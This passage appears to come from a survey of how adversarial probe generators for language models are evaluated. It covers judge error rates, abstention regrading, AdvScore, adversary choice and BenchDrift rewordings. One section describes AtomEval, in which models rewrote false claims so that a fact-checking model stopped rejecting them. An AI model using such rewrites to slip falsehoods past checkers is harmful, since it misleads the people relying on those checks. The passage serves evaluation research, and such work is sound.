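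Some metrics of difficulty don't use a reference answer. *QueST* (2025), a method for generating hard programming problems, measures difficulty by how much a model's solutions disagree. Like R-Zero's reward, this measure can be high for an ambiguous problem, so it could favour a generator like A. However, *AutoCode* (2025) reports correlations of up to 0.60 between difficulty and human experts' ratings of the quality of generated programming problems. Models were unreliable at judging quality directly, and their estimates of difficulty correlated with the human quality ratings at only about 0.18. Difficulty may therefore be a reasonable guide to quality in a pool of mostly sound problems, but a correlation of 0.18 is too weak for choosing individual probes.

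### The same generators with imperfect judges

The true validated error rates are 12.0% for A and 16.0% for B. Suppose a single judge checks every failure, with a true-accept rate of 90% and a false-accept rate of 15%.

| Measured valid failures per probe written | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 12.0% | 16.0% | 9.8% |
| One imperfect judge | 19.4% | 17.1% | 9.1% |
| Majority of three such judges, with independent mistakes | 15.1% | 16.6% | 9.6% |

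The single judge ranks A ahead of B. On average, it accepts 108 of A's 120 genuine errors and about 86 of A's 570 failures on invalid probes, or about 194 in total. For B, it accepts 144 genuine errors and 27 failures on invalid probes, or 171 in total. B has more genuine errors, but A has so many invalid probes that accepting a small share of them puts A ahead.

More generally, A overtakes B whenever the false-accept rate is more than 4/39, or about 10%, of the true-accept rate. For the single judge, this ratio is 17%. A majority vote of three independent judges raises the true-accept rate to 97.2% and lowers the false-accept rate to 6.1%. The ratio is then 6%, so B correctly ranks above A.

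That depends on the judges making independent mistakes. If all three accept the same 15% of invalid probes because they share a blind spot, the vote removes only their wrongful rejections, and the measured rates become 20.2% for A and 18.3% for B. Even with independent judges, the remaining 1.5-point gap is about the size of the random variation between batches of 1,000 probes. If the researcher repeated the experiment with new probes, A would still come out ahead about one time in six. The correction for judge error described earlier can recover the true rates on average if the researcher knows how often the judges accept each kind of probe.

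Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *AtomEval* how far the raw and checked rates can diverge. They had GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B rewrite false claims so that a fact-checking model would no longer reject them. One claim was that the film *Reign Over Me* was made in 2010, while the evidence gave the year as 2007. Mistral's rewrite changed the year to 2007, and the fact-checker stopped rejecting it. The usual attack success rate counts this as a success, although the rewrite no longer made the false claim. GPT-4.1's rewrite also got past the fact-checker, but it kept the year as 2010.

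In the most extreme case, rewrites that dropped or weakened parts of the claim had a raw success rate of 78.40% (294 of 375 claims), but only one rewrite (0.27%) both succeeded and passed the check for keeping the original false claim.

Cen and colleagues used an automatic gate for this check and compared it with human labels on 400 rewrites. The published precision and recall imply that the gate accepted 170 of 180 valid rewrites (94%) and 40 of 220 invalid ones (18%). These rates are close to the invented judge's and would also put generator A ahead of B, 21.7% to 18.4%.

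The gate can't be equally error-prone on every kind of rewrite. If it had accepted 18% of the bad rewrites in the extreme case, about 50 would have got through, but at most one did. It must be much better at detecting a missing detail than at detecting some other changes, so a generator that makes those other changes would have an unfair advantage.

### Giving credit for abstention

The ranking can also change if the researcher regrades the replies to invalid probes. Suppose all the invalid probes are ill-posed and the correct reply to each is now "this cannot be answered". The target originally matched the reference answer on 30 of A's invalid probes, 20 of B's and 2 of C's. Those replies become errors, because the target should have abstained. The result for the other invalid probes depends on how often the target abstained.

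| Share of the original failures on invalid probes in which the target had abstained | Error rate for A | Error rate for B | Error rate for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 36.0% | 11.8% |
| Half | 43.5% | 27.0% | 10.9% |
| All | 15.0% | 18.0% | 10.0% |

B overtakes A only if the target had abstained in more than about 92% of these failures. The number of valid failures per probe written stays the same, since it excludes failures on invalid probes.

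After regrading, the errors on ill-posed probes are genuine, but they show something different from errors on valid probes. In the middle row, 315 of A's 435 errors are failures to abstain. A might therefore be the best source of questions for an abstention test, even though B is better at finding questions the target should be able to answer. A combined rate hides this difference, so it is better to report the two kinds of error separately.

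Regrading also depends on accurate judges. If they mistake an ambiguous question for a sound one, the question keeps its old reference answer and the target gets no credit for abstaining. Threshold scoring, described in the previous section, depends less on the judges because it never counts an abstention as a wrong answer.

### People working with generators

The winner also depended on the metric in an older experiment with real questions. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) tested generative annotation assistants, models that suggest questions to crowdworkers. Each worker read a Wikipedia passage and wrote five questions, highlighting each answer in the text. The assistant suggested a question for the chosen answer, and the worker could accept it, edit it, ask for another or ignore it. In some settings the assistant also suggested the answer.

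The target was a reading model trained on SQuAD, adversarial questions written by people, and the generated SynQA questions mentioned earlier. Base pay was the same in every setting, but workers whose task was to fool the target also earned a bonus for each confirmed failure. Three other workers judged whether each question was valid. Each of the 20 settings produced 2,000 validated questions.

The settings differed in how the assistant chose its suggestions. Likelihood sampling first showed workers the questions to which the assistant assigned the highest probability. Uncertainty sampling started with those on which the target was least confident. Adversarial sampling started with those on which the target's answer overlapped least with the intended one, regardless of the question's quality. This selects for failures that no one has checked, so a suggestion paired with the wrong answer would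 tend to appear near the top. Bartolo and colleagues expected adversarial sampling to give lower-quality suggestions, but hoped that workers could turn them into good questions.

The next table shows the six settings in which the assistant suggested answers as well as questions. "Combined" means the assistant learned from both SQuAD and AdversarialQA, the collection of adversarial questions from *Beat the AI*. The last five columns give the word-overlap scores of new reading models, each trained on the 2,000 questions from one setting. Three of them cover the parts of AdversarialQA that people wrote against BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, listed from weakest to strongest. MRQA is a mixture of 12 reading tests.

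| Assistant's training data and sampling | Median time per question (s) | Validated error rate | Time per validated failure (s) | MRQA | SQuAD | BiDAF part | BERT part | RoBERTa part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA, likelihood | 38.5 | 5.63% | 988 | 55.9 | 83.8 | 49.7 | 40.3 | 30.7 |
| AdversarialQA, adversarial | 44.2 | 9.46% | 668 | 55.2 | 83.9 | 48.7 | 36.2 | 30.3 |
| AdversarialQA, uncertainty | 49.9 | 7.80% | 854 | 56.3 | 84.8 | 51.3 | 38.9 | 30.6 |
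| Combined, likelihood | 45.9 | 2.90% | 2,196 | 56.4 | 85.2 | 51.1 | 37.5 | 28.1 |
| Combined, adversarial | 56.3 | 9.53% | 785 | 55.5 | 83.5 | 48.4 | 35.5 | 29.3 |
| Combined, uncertainty | 57.6 | 4.48% | 1,841 | 55.2 | 83.4 | 47.4 | 36.6 | 27.8 |

The setting in the first row was the fastest, at 38.5 seconds per question, and produced the best training data for the BERT and RoBERTa parts. The fifth setting had the highest validated error rate, 9.53%, but the second was so close that the difference could easily be chance. The second setting also had the lowest time per validated failure, 668 seconds, which matters most to someone paying workers by the hour to find failures. The fourth setting was the best for training a model to do well on SQuAD and had the lowest validated error rate of the six.

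All six settings did better than people working without an assistant, who had a validated error rate of 1.86% and took 61.5 seconds per question and 4,863 seconds per validated failure. Suggesting the answer also helped. With the assistant from the second row but no suggested answers, the error rate was 6.30% and each validated failure took 1,262 seconds.

More validated failures didn't always mean better training data. In one of the other settings, workers weren't trying to fool a target model and used an assistant trained only on SQuAD, with adversarial sampling. Their validated error rate was 4.02%, more than twice that of the unaided workers who were trying to fool the target. But a model trained on their questions scored 26.1 on the BERT part, compared with 34.2 for one trained on the unaided workers' questions. Adversarial sampling probably produced many failures that were of little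 use for training.

These figures measure people and assistants together, so they can't show how the assistants rank as generators on their own. Workers asked for fewer than one suggestion per question on average, and they could rewrite whatever they received, so a poor suggestion might still have led to a good question.

The judges' agreement was also only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46. Kappa is 0 when judges agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. If 80% of the questions were valid, judges like the invented one above, with a true-accept rate of 90% and a false-accept rate of 15%, would have a kappa of 0.48. Other combinations give the same value, so kappa alone doesn't determine the actual rates. One such judge was enough to reverse the order of A and B. Using three judges, checking some questions by hand and removing workers with low validity rates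 should have reduced the problem.

The abstract describes a fivefold improvement in "model fooling rates", but the figure is based on the validated error rate, which rose from 1.86% to 9.53%. The tables don't give error rates before validation, so they can't show whether adversarial sampling also led to more invalid questions, or whether the raw fooling rate would have ranked the settings differently.

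### A score based on the gap between people and models

Sung and colleagues propose a metric, AdvScore, that rewards questions skilled people get right and skilled models get wrong. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and questions' difficulty together from a table of right and wrong answers. The chance that someone with skill β correctly answers a question with difficulty θ is

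p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ))).

When skill equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The question's discrimination, γ, sets how quickly that chance rises with skill. If γ is close to zero, skill makes almost no difference.

The first of the score's three parts is the margin, μ, which is the chance that a skilled person answers correctly minus the chance that a skilled model does. "Skilled" means above the average for one's own group, and the calculation uses the mean skill of those who qualify. The second part, δ, is meant to measure disagreement among experts, who are people at least one standard deviation above the human average in skill. It is the mean deviation of their estimated chances of answering correctly.

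The third part is a bonus for questions that separate strong from weak respondents. The information that a question gives about someone's skill is γ²p(1 − p), and the total information is the area under this curve across all levels of skill. Since p rises with skill at the rate γp(1 − p), that area is γ times the total rise in p from 0 to 1, which is simply γ. Sung and colleagues convert it to a bonus, κ = 1 − e^(−γ), so the full score is

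AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ) = μ / (1 + δ) × (2 − e^(−γ)).

A question's score can't exceed 2, and a dataset's score is the average over its questions. The table gives the published results for four datasets. TrickMe contains the Quizbowl questions that Wallace and colleagues collected, and AdvQA contains the 182 questions from Sung and colleagues' own contest. FM2 contains claims to check, and Bamboogle contains two-step general-knowledge questions.

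| Dataset | AdvScore | Margin (μ) | Disagreement (δ) | Bonus (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

(The text of the paper gives TrickMe's margin as 0.13. The table's 0.09 must be the right figure, because it leads to a score of about 0.14, while 0.13 would lead to about 0.20.)

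A good metric should give low scores to defective questions. In the invented test below, skilled people have an average skill of 1 and skilled models an average of 0. The scores omit the discount for disagreement, which would be small in these cases.

| Question | Estimated chance for people | Estimated chance for models | Margin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and harder for models (θ = 0.5, γ = 2) | 73% | 27% | 0.46 | 0.86 |
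| Nobody gets it right (γ = 2) | 9% | 1% | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Ambiguous, with everyone equally likely to choose either reading | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Miskeyed, with an error that human experts share | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.59 |

A question that nobody gets right should have an extremely high estimated difficulty, which would bring both chances, and so the score, close to zero. But with few responses, the method pulls each estimate towards the average. The second row assumes ten people and ten models, roughly the number that answered each AdvQA question, so the score is low but not zero.

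The evenly ambiguous question scores zero because its γ is zero, which removes the margin. The discount for disagreement has no effect on it. Every expert has the same estimated 50% chance of choosing the writer's reading, so δ is zero even though half of them give one answer and half the other. The discount is larger for a valid question that separates good experts from very good ones. If γ is 3 and θ is 1.5, experts with skills of 1 and 2 have an 18% and an 82% chance of answering correctly, and the discount lowers the score by 24%.

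That protection fails if people tend to choose the writer's reading and models don't. The question about the sky in *The Ninth Wave* has a published score of 0.188. Sung and colleagues attribute this fairly low score to disagreement, but the question's δ of 0.106 lowers the score by only about a tenth, from 0.21. Its κ is 0.963, so it gets nearly the full bonus for discrimination. These values imply a margin of about 0.11, far below the 58-point gap between people's and models' raw success rates. The fitting method seems to have shrunk that gap, which lowered the score more than the discount for disagreement did.

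The miskeyed question scores highest. Suppose the question is which planet is closest to Earth on average, and the reference answer is Venus. Many well-informed people would agree, but the correct answer is Mercury. A model that answers "Mercury" would create a large margin, and the experts' agreement on the wrong answer would keep δ near zero. A real fit would probably shrink this margin too. Regret has the same weakness when the reference solver shares the writer's mistake. The three writers with the highest AdvScores in the contest won prizes of $500, $250 and $100, so someone could have done well by writing questions based on popular misconceptions.

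The sign of the margin needs care. Since γ is always positive, the margin for every question in a dataset depends on the same comparison between the average skill of the people and that of the models. If the models have the higher skill, every margin is negative, including those for questions that people answered better. One Bamboogle question asks for the father of the father of observational astronomy. People answered it correctly 32% of the time and models 17%, yet its score is −0.340. (One FM2 question has a positive margin of 0.02, which shouldn't be possible if all the margins came from one fit. But the paper also gives two different margins for the same TrickMe question, so its tables probably come from different fits.)

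A negative average therefore means that the sampled models are more skilled at this kind of question than the sampled people. It doesn't mean that the questions are defective or that the models make no mistakes on them. If a target fails 20% of a set of valid probes and skilled people fail 40%, the target's failures are still errors. The result also depends on which people answer. Crowdworkers answered the Bamboogle questions, and a panel of historians and scientists might have produced a positive margin on the same set.

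Once the margin is negative, the other parts of the score have the opposite of their intended effect. More disagreement among experts raises the score towards zero, and better discrimination lowers it. A set of evenly ambiguous questions would score 0 and rank above Bamboogle. The problem grows as models improve. Bamboogle and FM2 had negative margins from 2022, and the newest models in the study date from 2024. A developer testing a stronger model could still use the raw human success rate as evidence that a question is answerable, but the margin would no longer be a sensible way to rank generators.

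### Which target the questions were selected against

All of these measures also depend on the target. A generator that has already tried its questions on one target will usually look better on that target than on another. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect for questions selected from existing tests. Each of 18 models served in turn as the adversary, the model whose strengths decide which questions stay in the test. The selection method trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representation of each question and removes the questions that most of the classifiers get right.

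Stronger adversaries left harder questions for every model. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. On the questions selected with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%.

However, the ranking of the models changed with the adversary. A model nearly always fell several places when the adversary was built from the same base model, and it never rose. Some of the other changes were probably due to chance, because the MNLI scores were so close that a few answers could alter the order.

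Suppose one generator searches for the weak points of target X and another for those of target Y, and they are otherwise equally good. The first will probably have a higher validated error rate on X and the second on Y. A fairer comparison would use several targets that neither generator had been used on. But if the aim is to find weaknesses in X, adapting to it is appropriate, and only the results on X matter.

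Phang and colleagues also found that selection favoured questions on which people disagreed. Five crowdworkers had labelled each question in MNLI and a similar test, SNLI. Agreement was consistently high for the questions the method removed first and lower for those that remained, and it fell further as the adversary became stronger. Unlike most of the benchmark audits described earlier, this comparison covers both questions that models find easy and questions they find hard. The result fits the prediction that selection raises the share of defective questions, but low agreement can also mean that a valid question is difficult, and Phang and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

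Questions that people wrote against a live model gave similar results, based on less data. In the second and third rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, the writers targeted RoBERTa-large, which scored well below chance on the finished questions. Most other models scored about at chance. Reporting only RoBERTa's error rate would have overstated how hard the questions were for models in general.

### Counting changes in both directions

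When a generator rewrites existing questions, researchers can count only the answers that change from right to wrong, or also those that change from wrong to right. Most attack studies count only the first kind. *JevAdvBench* (2026), which tests attacks on a decision model called Jev, leaves out every question the model already gets wrong, and Cen and colleagues do the same with claims. This works for finding new weaknesses, but it can't show whether the rewrites make the questions harder overall.

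In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) count both kinds. Their system, BenchDrift, rewords problems in ways that should keep the answer the same, such as by changing the tone, the order of information or the format. One language model writes the rewordings, a second rejects those that would change the answer, and a third marks the tested model's replies. A problem counts as changed if any of its rewordings changes the result. The table shows two of the 24 combinations of model and test, with the last two columns calculated from the others. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH-Hard contains harder ones.

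| | Accuracy on the original wording | Changed from right to wrong, of all problems | Changed from wrong to right, of all problems | Share of right answers lost | Share of wrong answers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 on GSM8K | 93.4% | 55.2% | 5.8% | 59% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B on MATH-Hard | 9.0% | 9.0% | 37.6% | 100% | 41% |

Under the usual one-way count, the rewordings did more damage to Mistral-7B than to Phi-4, because they broke all of Mistral-7B's right answers. But as a share of all problems, Phi-4 lost a net 49.4 points and Mistral-7B gained a net 28.6. Thakur and colleagues conclude that strong models lose far more from rewording than they gain. Part of this is arithmetic, since a model that is right 93.4% of the time can gain at most 6.6 points. The rewordings corrected a larger share of Phi-4's wrong answers than they broke of its right ones.

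The net effect of a particular kind of rewording also depends on the target's accuracy. Across all the models, turning a problem into a short program specification made 41.2% of right answers wrong and 21.6% of wrong answers right. At those rates, a target with 90% accuracy would lose 37 percentage points and gain 2, while one with 30% accuracy would lose 12 and gain 15. A generator that used this rewording would look adversarial with the first target and helpful with the second.

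The rates also depend on the number of rewordings, because a problem counts as changed if any rewording changes it. Thakur and colleagues give an average of 20.2 rewordings per problem in one place and roughly 13 in another. If each rewording independently had a 5% chance of turning a right answer wrong, 64% of right answers would turn wrong at least once in 20 rewordings, and 49% in 13. Two generators are therefore comparable on this measure only if they get the same number of rewordings per problem.

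Random variation in the target's replies can add up in the same way. *JevAdvBench* limits this by sending each question three times and requiring at least two wrong answers for a success. It also found that the model failed unaltered questions it normally gets right in 4 of 2,388 requests (0.17%). BenchDrift runs each wording once, at a setting meant to remove randomness. At *JevAdvBench*'s rate, chance alone would turn about 3% of right answers wrong at least once over 20 rewordings, so it is unlikely to explain much of BenchDrift's result.

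Invalid rewordings could matter more. If a rewording accidentally changes the answer or drops a necessary fact, a target that replies correctly to the new version is marked wrong. This nearly always turns a right answer into a wrong one, so mistakes by the validating model would mainly increase the rate of changes from right to wrong. When Thakur and colleagues kept the same rewriting model but used a different model to validate and mark, that rate fell on average from 45.9% to 36.2%, while the rate of changes from wrong to right fell only from 28.8% to 26.0%. This would be expected if the first validator had let through more invalid rewordings, although the change of marking model could also have caused it. No humans checked the validator's decisions.

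The main example in the paper may be one of these bad rewordings. The original problem gives the thickness of some books and asks for the total, and Phi-4 correctly answers 188 mm. The rewording splits the problem into smaller questions, and Phi-4 replies that there is insufficient information. The excerpt printed in the paper contains the questions but none of the measurements. If the full version also left them out, Phi-4 was right to abstain. This kind of rewording broke 48.9% of right answers, more than any of the other 31, so it would rank first by damage done. Human judges would need to check a sample of these rewordings to find out how much of that lead comes from missing information.
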